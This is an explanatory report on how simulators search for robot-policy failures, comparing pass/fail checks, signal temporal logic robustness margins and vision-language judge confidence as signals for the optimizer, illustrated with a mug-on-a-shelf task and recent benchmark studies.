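# Pass/fail, margin and judge-confidence signals in the search for robot failures

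## How a simulator is searched for robot failures

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers usually look for its weaknesses in a simulator first, where failures do no damage and a computer can run thousands of trials. Most random trials of a mature policy succeed and reveal little, so engineers often let an optimizer use the results of earlier trials to choose the conditions for the next ones. This kind of search is called falsification, which means looking for any input or condition that makes a system break its specification.

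Falsification was developed for testing cyber-physical systems, meaning software that controls physical machinery such as cars and aircraft. It searches for a case where the system violates its specification, whereas verification tries to prove that no such case exists. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) class falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees. A search may find no counterexample only because it did not test the cases where the system fails.

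After each trial, the optimizer needs a number to learn from. This can be a pass or fail, the distance to failure (the margin) computed from a formal rule, or the confidence of an AI model that judges a video of the trial. The choice affects how many trials the search needs and whether the failures it finds are real.

### A mug on a shelf

The example throughout is an invented task in which a robot has to put a mug on a shelf. The mug must never tilt 30 degrees or more, and it must end more than 2 cm inside the shelf's edge. The robot makes four attempts. Each is a rollout, one complete trial of the policy in the simulator under fixed conditions.

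| Rollout | Maximum tilt | Final distance inside the edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10° | 6 cm | pass |
| B | 24° | 6 cm | pass |
| C | 24° | 3 cm | pass |
| D | 27° | 1 cm | fail |

### The loop

Engineers first write down the specification and decide which conditions, called search parameters, the optimizer may vary. For the mug, these might include the friction of the shelf, the mug's starting position, the brightness of the room and the pose of the camera. The optimizer picks a value for each, the simulator builds the scene, and the policy runs in it until it finishes or runs out of time. An instrument scores the rollout, and the score goes back to the optimizer, which picks again. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes this loop as ending when it finds a counterexample or has covered enough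 of the possible scenarios. The search is also commonly limited to a fixed number of rollouts.

The optimizer treats the policy as a black box, using only the parameters it picked and the scores that came back. For large neural networks, there is often no alternative. Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too big for methods that analyse the weights directly.

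Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, ran the whole search loop on vision-language-action (VLA) policies, robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They took scenes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household-style tasks, and let the optimizer vary 25 numbers: object positions, the camera's pose, the position of the light, and the colours of the table background and of reflections. The optimizer proposed eight scenes in each round. A repair step then moved objects back wherever the new layout no longer matched the instruction, for example if a bowl described as "next to the plate" had been moved away from it. The policy ran four times in each scene, because it can succeed on one run and fail on the next under the same conditions. The failure rate is the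 share of repeated rollouts that fail under the same conditions.

The three tested policies succeeded on more than 96% of attempts at the standard tasks. With 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes, the search still found hundreds of scenes in which a policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once.

### Steering the search and deciding what failed

A score in this loop can determine whether a rollout counts as a failure, a decision called the verdict. It can also help the optimizer make a better next choice than a guess. The number given to the optimizer is called the failure signal, and it doesn't have to be the verdict.

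Corso and colleagues use a safety property to decide whether a rollout is a failure and a cost function to steer the search. They design the cost to fall below a threshold exactly when the rollout breaks the property, so the cost can do both. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) states the usual version for rules in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time: a rollout whose robustness value is below zero is a counterexample.

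Zhao and colleagues used separate signals to judge rollouts and to steer the search. LIBERO's built-in success check decided whether each rollout passed. The steering score started from the failure rate, then lost points if the search had already found many failures in scenes that the policy represented internally in a similar way, and lost more if the scene had needed repair. They also set the failure rate to zero whenever all four rollouts failed, because they planned to retrain the policy on its own successes and such a scene provided none. A scene with four failures therefore earned no more credit than a scene with no failures. That would be absurd as a verdict, but it is a sensible way to steer the optimizer towards useful scenes.

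A poor failure signal wastes rollouts, while a poor verdict puts false failures into the results or leaves real ones out. Simulator verdicts are less reliable than they look. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the hand-written success checkers of three manipulation benchmarks and confirmed 61 defects across 49 tasks. Forty defects caused checkers to accept unfinished attempts, such as one in which the robot lifted a bottle 3 cm but never shook it. The other 21 caused them to reject successful attempts, such as one in which the robot placed a stapler on its mat but turned by 5 degrees. When they repaired the checkers and scored the same rollouts again, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed.

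The 9.1% comes from ordinary evaluation runs, in which no optimizer was searching for failures. A falsifier could make the problem worse. If a checker wrongly rejects staplers that sit a few degrees off, an optimizer rewarded for failures will tend to keep producing them. A sensible precaution is to steer the search with a fast, informative signal and confirm the failures it finds with a slower, more trustworthy check.

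### Three failure signals

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for scoring a rollout, which it calls verifiers, and sorts them by where the judgment comes from: a person, a rule fixed in advance, a neural network that judges behaviour, or signals that the policy or a predictive model already computes, such as its own uncertainty. It compares these families on availability (how easily, early and often scores can be obtained) and credibility (how informative a high score is about the task). Credibility tends to fall as availability rises. Of the three signals compared in this report, pass/fail and margin come from fixed rules, and judge confidence comes from a neural network.

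In simulation, the pass/fail signal normally comes from what Wan and colleagues call a goal predicate, a true-or-false test on the state of the simulated world at the end of the task. Most benchmarks already include one, so using it takes the engineer no extra work, and it can be enough to guide a search. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) gave their search only success and failure labels. They trained a classifier on those labels to estimate which untried scenes would fail, and the search favoured scenes that had a high estimate and were far from those already tested. One policy, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded in 64.4% of the scenes chosen by a baseline method and 34.7% of those chosen by the guided search. The signal's weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between A, B and C in the mug example, and where failures are rare, nearly every rollout returns the same value.

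The robustness margin is computed from a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language that Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004 for statements about quantities over time, such as "tilt always stays below 30 degrees". The margin is positive if the rollout keeps the rule and negative if the rollout breaks the rule, and its size gives the distance from the boundary between the two. Wan and colleagues illustrate it with a gripper that must close within 0.25 m of a table. Closing at 0.05 m scores higher than closing at 0.2 m, and closing at 0.3 m scores below zero. The margin is a graded signal because two passing rollouts can have different scores. To use it, somebody has to write the rule, and the simulator has to report every quantity in the rule.

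A vision-language judge is a model that takes video or images and a task description, and returns an opinion on whether the robot succeeded. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on generating robot videos, used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 received 32 frames and the instruction, and returned a success flag, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. On 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes, its flag matched the human label 78 times, where random guessing would average 50. Engineers can get a finer score by reading the probabilities the model gives to "success" and "failure" instead of its written answer. A judge's score can replace a robustness margin as a kind of surrogate robustness. How well this works is uncertain, because an optimizer can lower the score by finding scenes that confuse the judge rather than scenes where the robot fails.

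### The optimizers

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of search parameters from a probability distribution, keeps the best-scoring fraction (the elite set) and refits the distribution to it. Over several rounds, the batches concentrate around the conditions that score best. Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos applied the method to falsification in 2012, according to the literature review in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025).

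CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples candidates from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution in many dimensions. After each batch, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates and stretches or narrows the distribution along the directions that led to improvement. Hansen and Ostermeier published it in 1996, and Zhao and colleagues used it as the optimizer in the search they ran on VLA policies.

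Bayesian optimization fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. For every untried point *x*, the model gives a prediction *m(x)* and an uncertainty *s(x)*. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule that picks the point with the largest *m(x)* + λ*s(x)*, where a bigger λ means more exploring. Bayesian optimization suits rollouts that take a lot of compute because it reuses every past result, but it works poorly with many parameters, and the time to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of results.

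### One failure, the likeliest failure, or the probability of failure

People who say they are "testing for failures" may be doing any of three tasks that Corso and colleagues define. Falsification, in the strict sense, means finding any *x* that breaks the specification. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the *x* with the highest *p(x)* among those that break it, where *p* describes how often each condition occurs in the real environment. Failure probability estimation means estimating the total chance of a failure when conditions occur according to *p*.

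In the mug example, a failure on a greasy shelf in a nearly dark kitchen would satisfy the first task. It might be useless for the second if the robot also fails when the mug is 5 cm to the left of its usual spot, which happens every day. The third task requires considering all the failing conditions together. It differs from measuring the failure rate, which means repeating the rollout under one fixed set of conditions.

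A search for failures finds them more often than they would occur in the real world, so the share of failures among its rollouts is not the failure probability. For example, GR00T-N1.6's 34.7% success rate was measured on scenes that an algorithm had picked for being dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for this bias by weighting each rollout by *p(x)*/*q(x)*, where *p* is the real-world distribution of scenes and *q* is the distribution the search sampled from. This requires a known *q* and a believable *p*, and there is no agreed *p* for kitchens.

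A model of the environment is easier to obtain in aviation. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways in images, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway and recording only whether detection failed. They chose to estimate the probability of failure, reasoning that doing this well also finds failures and makes it possible to identify the most likely one. In the recent searches on VLA policies, Kanwal's group and Zhao's group instead wanted a large and varied collection of failures, since an engineer learns little more from fifty versions of the same failure than from one.

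### Why VLA policies make the choice harder

Rollouts of these policies are slow. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that running 2,000 LIBERO episodes one after another took about 14 hours, or roughly 25 seconds each. *RoboScope Kit* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard evaluator took 17.5 hours on four GPUs to run 5,000 episodes of RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots.

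Better engineering has cut these times to about 18 minutes in the first case and 66 in the second. A search can use only part of that gain. Both groups ran a list of episodes fixed in advance, so many simulators could work through it in parallel. An optimizer has to wait for one batch of scores before it can choose the next, and Bayesian optimization in its basic form chooses a single point at a time. Wu and colleagues also saved time by not rendering camera images that the policy never reads, but a judge in the loop would need some images of its own. The number of rollouts therefore still matters, and a signal that gives more information per rollout is useful.

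The other difficulty is that many household tasks have no ready numerical rule. The mug task has one only because its specification names 30 degrees and 2 cm. It is unclear how far a bottle must move to count as shaken, or whether a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as in the cup. One of the checkers that Song and colleagues audited accepted a straw in that position. A margin would have the same problem, because if the rule leaves out a condition, the margin gives a precise distance to the wrong boundary.

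Carefully written rules can catch more failures. *SafeManip* (2026) checked seven policies against reusable temporal-logic properties and found rollouts that reached the goal through unsafe behaviour, which an ordinary success metric counts as successes. But those checks use the simulator's exact record of object poses and contacts, and they return violations rather than margins. A vision-language judge can work from only the video and the instruction, so engineers would like to use its confidence as a margin.

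## Pass/fail signals and the plateau

A pass/fail signal is a function that takes the simulator's state and returns one of two values. The benchmark's success checker usually computes it. In the three benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, a rollout ends in success at the first state the checker accepts and fails if time runs out first.

For the mug task, let *b* be 1 (fail) if the rollout breaks the tilt limit or the distance limit, and 0 (pass) otherwise. The tilt limit applies to the whole rollout, so the simulator has to track the largest tilt so far. Rollouts A, B and C have *b* = 0, and D has *b* = 1.

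Suppose an optimizer makes the shelf a little more slippery each time, producing A, B and C in turn. The tilt grows from 10° to 24° and the final distance shrinks from 6 cm to 3 cm, so the robot is getting closer to failing. But the pass/fail signal is 0 each time, which gives the optimizer no reason to keep going in that direction. A region of search parameters where the signal is constant is called a plateau. Passes still show which conditions have been tried, but until the first failure, choosing what to try next is mostly guesswork. Once the optimizer has examples of both outcomes, it can start to estimate where the boundary between them lies.

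Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, measured how much results with the same pass/fail label can differ. They ran two policies 50 times each on a task in which the robot puts a chocolate pudding in a basket, and recorded how far each result was from the benchmark's threshold. One pass cleared the threshold by 57.9 mm and another by 0.056 mm. One failure missed by 14.9 mm, with the pudding in nearly the same place as in the closest pass. In another failure, the robot put a juice carton in the basket instead.

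### The cost of searching without direction

If the search picks conditions at random and each rollout fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of rollouts up to and including the first failure is *E* = 1/*p*. The search always runs at least one rollout. With probability 1 − *p* that rollout passes, and the search then needs another *E* rollouts on average. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

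The chance that *N* rollouts all pass is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this must equal 0.05, so *N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, *N* is close to 3/*p*.

| Failure probability *p* | Average rollouts to first failure | Chance that 100 rollouts find nothing | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 299 |
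| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |

At *p* = 0.001, a search takes 1,000 rollouts on average to find its first failure, but a search with a budget of 1,000 rollouts still has a 37% chance of finding none.

A *p* this small can easily occur. If the robot drops the mug only when the shelf is slippery, the room is dark and the mug starts far to the left, and each condition takes up a tenth of its range, then *p* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. This value depends on the ranges the engineer chose.

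At the LIBERO speeds that Choi and colleagues measured, 3,000 random rollouts take about 21 hours one after another, or about 27 minutes in parallel. For many purposes, that is fast enough that a more informative signal is unnecessary. Finding a one-in-a-million failure would take about 19 days with the same parallel set-up.

The formula also shows that a policy can get a perfect score by chance even if it sometimes fails. VLA-Adapter, one of the policies Mensah and Kress-Gazit tested, succeeded in all 50 rollouts of a task with two mugs and two plates. A policy that fails 5.8% of the time would still pass 50 independent rollouts in a row about one time in twenty.

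### When failures are common

None of this matters much if the robot fails often. *ROBOGATE* (2026) sampled 10,000 configurations for each of two robot arms, spread evenly over the search space. One arm succeeded 33.3% of the time and the other 74.3%. At those rates, 3 random rollouts with the first arm, or 11 with the second, give at least a 95% chance of finding a failure. Finding where success turned into failure was harder, so *ROBOGATE* ran another 10,000 rollouts in the regions where 30% to 70% of attempts had succeeded.

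Many current policies are in this position. Song and colleagues ran five of them on all 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0. The original checkers gave success rates from 46.2% to 93.9%, so even the best policy failed about once in 16 attempts.

A plateau can also consist of failures. Zhao and colleagues started from the benchmark's default scenes in their main experiments, but in an extra test they drew all 25 parameters uniformly from their full valid ranges, and the policies failed almost everywhere. Out of 800 scenes with four rollouts each, the weakest policy had no scene with both a success and a failure, and the strongest had about 179. This would satisfy an engineer who wants any failure, but not one who wants the mildest change that breaks the policy, because when nearly every scene fails, pass/fail results don't show which changes bring a scene closer to success.

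### Averaging repeated rollouts

The simplest way to get finer values from a pass/fail check is to run the same scene several times and use the failure rate. With *k* rollouts the estimate can take *k* + 1 values, so four rollouts give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the true rate is *f*, the standard error of the estimate is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*k*). When *f* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, the standard error is 0.25, as large as the gap between neighbouring values.

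If two scenes have true failure rates of 25% and 50%, four rollouts in each will rank them correctly 66% of the time, tie them 22% of the time and reverse them 13% of the time. Zhao and colleagues noted that such ties left their optimizer with little to learn from. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which tests whether learned simulators reproduce the failures of robot policies, also compares success rates between nearby conditions and gives no credit for ties.

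Adding rollouts reduces the standard error slowly. Cutting it from 0.25 to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts per scene instead of four, so a budget of 3,200 rollouts would cover 32 scenes instead of 800.

Averaging also does little on a plateau of passes. If a scene's true failure rate is 1%, four rollouts all pass 96% of the time, and the search gets the same zero as before. Repeats are also a slightly worse use of rollouts for finding a first failure, because they are all wasted if the scene is safe. Four rollouts in four random scenes are at least as likely to include a failure as four in one random scene.

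The method also requires the outcome to vary randomly when the conditions are fixed. Many VLA policies have a random step, because they generate each movement from random noise. But when Mensah and Kress-Gazit ran 36 LIBERO tasks three times each to measure how much their monitoring software slowed the simulator, the three runs of each task had byte-identical actions, states and outcomes. Averaging repeated runs in that set-up would give 0 or 1, however many runs the engineer did.

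Other simulators vary even when the engineer tries to make runs identical. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, ran one scenario twice from the same starting state with the same random seed. The renderer's first images from the overview camera still differed in 39% of their pixels, and the two rollouts had different lengths, although both succeeded. So before committing to repeats, it makes sense to run a few scenes several times and check whether the outcome ever changes. If it doesn't, the engineer can shift each object by a few millimetres between runs, but the resulting failure rate is then for a set of nearly identical scenes rather than one exact scene.

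### Counting completed subtasks

Another option is partial credit. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household activities, scores a rollout by the fraction of goal conditions it satisfies. In the mug task, D kept the tilt below 30° but ended too close to the edge, so it would score one half. A robot that tipped the mug and then dropped it would score zero.

Partial credit separates failures from each other, but A, B and C all meet both conditions, so each scores two out of two. A search that starts among passing rollouts therefore faces the same plateau. Partial credit is more useful for comparing policies that often fail, or for finding the worst failure once the search has found a few.

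It also requires somebody to choose the stages and decide how many points each is worth. RoboDojo, a benchmark that runs both in simulation and on real robots, has a task in which the robot stacks three bowls and returns its arms to where they started. The robot gets 100 points for finishing, 15 for having two bowls stacked upright with the gripper open, and 0 otherwise. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found that all six failures of π0.5, a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence, scored 15. In one, the robot had stacked the bowls correctly but left its arms out of place. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. These two failures got the same score even though they need different fixes.

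### Temporal rules with yes-or-no answers

Writing the requirement in temporal logic doesn't by itself give a graded signal. *SafeManip* and *ManiGuard* both use linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a version of temporal logic for sequences that end. It joins statements that are either true or false at each step with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One *SafeManip* rule is that whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until the robot releases it.

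Software turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a small number of states depending on which statements are true at each step. If the grasp slips, the automaton enters a rejecting state that it can't leave. In *ManiGuard*, the output is a 0 or 1 for every rule at every step, plus one verdict for the whole rollout.

*ManiGuard* converts each measurement to true or false before applying its logical rules, so the size of a near miss is lost. An object counts as upright if its tilt is within a limit, which is 45° for some tasks, 30° for others and 15° for containers full of liquid. A liquid counts as spilled once more than 15% of it has left the container. With a 30° limit, tilts of 10°, 24° and 29° all count as upright, and any rule that uses only that result treats them the same.

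*ManiGuard* has 200 household tasks in six families. Each task has an original version and four variants, which change the target object's colour, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the room, for a total of 1,000 scenarios. Peng and colleagues ran every policy three times in each scenario. For the policies they had fine-tuned on these tasks, 6% to 21% of successful rollouts broke a safety rule. Fine-tuned versions of π0 and its successor π0.5 succeeded almost equally often on the original tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), but broke safety rules in 23.8% and 17.5% of rollouts, respectively.

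The Clutter tasks show how large a plateau can get. In them, the robot has to pick an object out of crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. Seven policies ran 825 rollouts each, and none of the 5,775 rollouts broke a rule, even though the policies differed widely in ability. On the original scenes, the fine-tuned π0 completed 81.2% of its attempts, while the policies without fine-tuning completed none. An optimizer looking for safety violations in these tasks would have received the same value every time.

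A robot can also pass a safety rule by doing nothing. The three policies without fine-tuning had safe rates of 78% to 83%, but in between half and four-fifths of those safe rollouts, the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore also report violations among only the rollouts in which the robot touched one. A search for safety failures needs a similar condition, or it will treat scenes where the robot freezes as safe.

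### Counting violations per opportunity

*SafeManip* gets more than one bit from the same kind of rule by restarting the automaton. Each rule has a matching recovery condition, such as the robot holding the object securely again and then releasing it properly. Once that condition holds, the software resets the automaton and continues monitoring. It can then count how often a rule applied (*N*), how often the robot broke it (*V*) and how many steps the robot spent breaking it (*U*). The main scores are *V*/*N* and *U*/*N*. If the robot grasps objects ten times and loses its grip twice, *V*/*N* is 0.2.

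Dividing by *N* corrects for how much the robot attempts, since a policy that grasps nothing can't drop anything. *SafeManip* applied 20 rules to five policies on 50 RoboCasa365 tasks and seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of RoboCasa365 rollouts and 3% to 27% of LIBERO rollouts broke at least one rule. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. Successful rollouts still had 0.007 to 0.041 violations per opportunity, so this rate can separate two rollouts that both reached the goal.

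It can do that only if the robot broke a rule in at least one of them. A, B and C involve no slips or collisions, so they would tie at zero again. The ratio is also coarse in a single rollout. The robot releases an object only about twice in a RoboCasa365 rollout, so the score for the release rule will usually be 0, 0.5 or 1. *SafeManip* avoids this problem by pooling thousands of rollouts, which a search can't do for each scene it tries.

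The ratio isn't a probability either. For the rule against touching clean items after raw food, it ranged from 1.15 to 1.96, because one contact with raw food can lead to several violations. It also doesn't measure task failure. When *SafeManip* compared three training methods for the same model, the success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. An optimizer guided by this ratio would search for careless behaviour, which may or may not be what the engineer wants.

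The counts look trustworthy, at least on clean data. The software flagged 81 violations in recordings of humans operating the robots, and a human reviewer agreed with all of them. Changing six of the seven numerical thresholds behind the rules did not change the verdicts on those recordings. The seventh limits how long a forbidden contact may last, and doubling it from 20 to 40 frames cut agreement with the reviewer from 100% to 75%.

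### Is the verdict at least right?

There is still a good case for using pass/fail. Anyone designing a score that combines the mug's tilt with its distance from the edge has to decide how many degrees should count as much as a centimetre, and a bad choice can send the search the wrong way. A pass/fail signal needs no such conversion or weighting. It is also identical to the benchmark's verdict, so the optimizer can't improve its score without producing something the benchmark counts as a failure.

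However, someone had to choose the checker's thresholds. In the task with two mugs, each mug's centre must be within 30 mm of its plate's centre. π0.5 failed five times out of 50, and in every failure both mugs were resting on their plates, within 4 mm of the limit. A falsifier would have reported all five as failures, but the written instruction would allow counting them as successes, which raises π0.5's success rate from 90% to 100%.

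Song and colleagues looked for such errors systematically. A language model read each task's instruction and checker code, and proposed states on which the two might disagree. It built those states in the simulator and ran the unmodified checker. A second model, which didn't see the code, judged from images of the result whether the robot had done the task. Across 142 tasks, the checker behaved as predicted in 183 of 568 proposed states. The second model rejected about two-thirds of those, and removing duplicates left the 61 defects. Two human annotators confirmed all of them. The audit cost $0.78 per task in model fees, so there is little reason to skip it before a long search.

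The errors differ by benchmark. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects let unfinished attempts pass. In RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 defects caused correct attempts to be rejected, for example when a digit 8 was rotated by 180 degrees, which looks the same. RoboTwin 2.0 had both kinds of error, often because its checkers read the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of the fingers. In one case, the checker passed an attempt to place a computer mouse on a stand while the gripper was still holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand.

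A checker that is too lenient enlarges the plateau of passes and hides real failures in it. On a RoboTwin task in which the robot presses a bell, the success rate of the policy X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% once the checker required actual contact. With the original checker, a random search would need about 20 rollouts to find a failure, even though the policy really fails in about four out of five. The stapler check is too strict, so it creates false failures instead. The policy Evo-1 never succeeded under the original version but succeeded in most episodes under the repaired one.

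Stopping a rollout at the first success also causes errors. In one RoboTwin task, a stack of three blocks passed the check and was falling within 60 milliseconds. Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran 47 successful rollouts of the two-mug task, letting the policy continue for one more second, and the goal held for that whole second in only 16. The repaired checkers of Song and colleagues require success to last for one second and still accepted all 1,233 expert demonstrations used to test them.

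## Temporal-logic robustness margins

A success checker compares the mug's tilt with a 30-degree limit and reports only whether it passed, while a robustness margin also records how far the tilt was from that limit. An engineer writes the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), and fixed arithmetic then computes the margin as a single number from the requirement and the recorded rollout.

### Writing the rule

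The smallest piece of an STL rule is an atom, which compares a measured quantity with a constant, as in "tilt is below 30 degrees". The quantity can be anything computed from the state at one moment, such as the distance between two objects. Engineers build larger rules from atoms using "and", "or" and "not", along with three operators that each cover a chosen time window. "Always" requires a statement to hold at every moment in the window, and "eventually" requires it to hold at at least one moment. "P until Q" requires Q to hold at some moment in the window and P to hold at every moment before that.

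"If P then Q" is short for "not P, or Q". According to Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, most industrial requirements have the form "always, if P then Q", meaning that whenever some trigger occurs, a countermeasure must follow.

The mug task needs only the operators "always" and "and". The tilt must always stay below 30°, and the mug must be more than 2 cm inside the edge at the final step.

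### Turning the rule into a number

The margin of a statement is calculated from the margins of its atoms, the simplest statements it contains. In the table, ρ(P, *t*) is the margin of statement P at time *t*, and the window runs from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b*.

| Statement | Margin at time *t* |
|---|---|
| *x* > *c* | *x*(*t*) − *c* |
| *x* < *c* | *c* − *x*(*t*) |
| not P | −ρ(P, *t*) |
| P and Q | the smaller of ρ(P, *t*) and ρ(Q, *t*) |
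| P or Q | the larger of ρ(P, *t*) and ρ(Q, *t*) |
| always P | the infimum of ρ(P, *t′*) over all *t′* in the window |
| eventually P | the supremum of ρ(P, *t′*) over all *t′* in the window |
| P until Q | for each *t′* in the window, the smaller of ρ(Q, *t′*) and the lowest margin of P before *t′*; then the supremum of these |

For a rollout recorded in steps, the infimum is the smallest value and the supremum is the largest. The margin for "always" therefore depends on the worst step, and the margin for "eventually" depends on the best one.

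Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, gave this recursive definition for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler (2010) restated it for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review, still defines robustness the same way.

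For the mug, the tilt part of the margin is 30 minus the largest tilt, and the distance part is the final distance minus 2. The values for the four rollouts, in raw units, are as follows.

| Rollout | Tilt part | Distance part | Margin of the whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 − 10 = 20 | 6 − 2 = 4 | min(20, 4) = 4 |
| B | 30 − 24 = 6 | 6 − 2 = 4 | min(6, 4) = 4 |
| C | 30 − 24 = 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 | min(6, 1) = 1 |
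| D | 30 − 27 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | min(3, −1) = −1 |

Unlike the pass/fail signal, the margin separates C from A. If an optimizer makes the shelf more slippery and the margin drops from 4 to 1, that drop is a reason to continue in the same direction. A and B still tie, because the margin is a minimum and depends only on its smallest term.

Falsification tools for control systems have long used an optimizer to try to push the margin below zero, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

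### What the sign and size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a rollout with a positive margin always follows the rule and one with a negative margin always breaks it. This property, called soundness, lets the margin also serve as the pass/fail verdict.

A margin of exactly zero doesn't show whether a rule was satisfied. If the mug tilts to exactly 30 degrees, it breaks the rule "below 30" but keeps the rule "at most 30". The tilt margin is 0 under both rules because it measures only the distance to the boundary, not whether the boundary itself is allowed. Software therefore has to pick a convention, and Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied.

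If a rollout has a margin of size *r*, any other rollout whose compared quantities all differ from the first one's by less than *r* at every moment gets the same verdict. For C, that covers any rollout that stays less than 1 degree and 1 cm away from it.

The margin can understate how far a signal can move before it breaks a rule. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the rule "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". Each half has a margin of 1, so the "or" does too, although the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule. They proved that this can't happen when a rollout satisfies a rule made only of "and" and "always", such as the mug rule.

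The margin alone doesn't guarantee anything about the search parameters. An engineer can't use a margin of 4 to work out how much more slippery the shelf can get, because a small change in friction could produce a very different movement. To show that nearby starting conditions are safe, Fainekos and Pappas also need a bound on how much the trajectory can change when the starting conditions change slightly. If the bound is smaller than the margin, all those starting conditions are safe. Such a bound is hard to get for a large neural network, so for these policies the margin can guide the search but can't prove that nearby scenes are safe.

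### Ranking failures by severity

Margins also distinguish one failure from another, which a pass/fail signal can't do. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) treats the failure with the lower margin as more severe. D has a margin of −1, and a rollout that leaves the mug 3 cm beyond the edge has a margin of −5, so an optimizer that has found D can keep searching towards the more severe failure.

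In Mensah and Kress-Gazit's pudding task, the rollout with the juice carton scored −448.5 mm, far below the near miss at −14.9 mm. That order is sensible, but a reader cannot tell from the −448.5 mm score alone that the robot took the wrong object.

A lower margin also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. A mug that ends 1 cm inside the edge (margin −1) is merely badly placed, while one that ends 1 cm beyond it (margin −3) may fall and break. Mugs with margins of −3 and −5 are probably both broken, though their margins differ by the same amount.

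*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a severity score for VLA policies from STL margins. In its example, contact force is limited to 200 N, and contacts of 201 N and 500 N both break the limit, with margins of −1 and −300. The score for each rule is the size of the violation divided by a fixed scale, capped at 1. The scale for this rule is 200 N, so the two contacts score 0.005 and 1. A rollout's severity is the score of its worst violation.

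Twenty-four policies were tested on LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 with the tasks unchanged. Fifteen policies succeeded on more than 90% of LIBERO attempts, yet 18% to 28% of their rollouts broke a safety rule. The policies ranked differently by the severity of violations than by their frequency. OpenVLA-7B had the smallest share of rollouts that were successful but unsafe, at 10.8%, partly because many of its unsafe rollouts failed the task, but its average severity was the third worst of 18.

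This severity score would be a poor failure signal for a search. Every safe rollout scores 0, which brings back the plateau, and every contact above 400 N scores 1. An optimizer should use the margin itself, and the severity score is better kept for reporting.

### Margins in time

The margin described so far measures how far a quantity is from its limit, but it may not show how close the robot came to being late. Suppose the mug must be more than 2 cm inside the edge at some point within 20 seconds. One robot places it 6 cm inside after 8 seconds, and another does the same after 19.5 seconds. Both have a margin of 4 cm, but the second robot would have failed if it had been one second slower.

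Donzé and Maler defined time robustness for such cases. The left time robustness of an atom at time *t* is the length of time for which its truth value has already stayed the same, with a plus sign if the atom is true and a minus sign if it is false. Right time robustness uses the length of time for which the value will stay the same after *t*. The "and", "or" and temporal operators combine these signed lengths with minimums and maximums, as before.

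In the example, left time robustness is 12 seconds for the first robot and 0.5 seconds for the second, if the mug stays where it was put. Delaying every event by less than that amount would not change the robot's verdict. Right time robustness is the equivalent limit for events that happen earlier.

An engineer can also combine the two kinds of margin by requiring extra room, say 3 cm beyond the rule's minimum, and calculating how late the robot could have been while still having that much. Requiring more room can reduce the allowable delay but never increase it.

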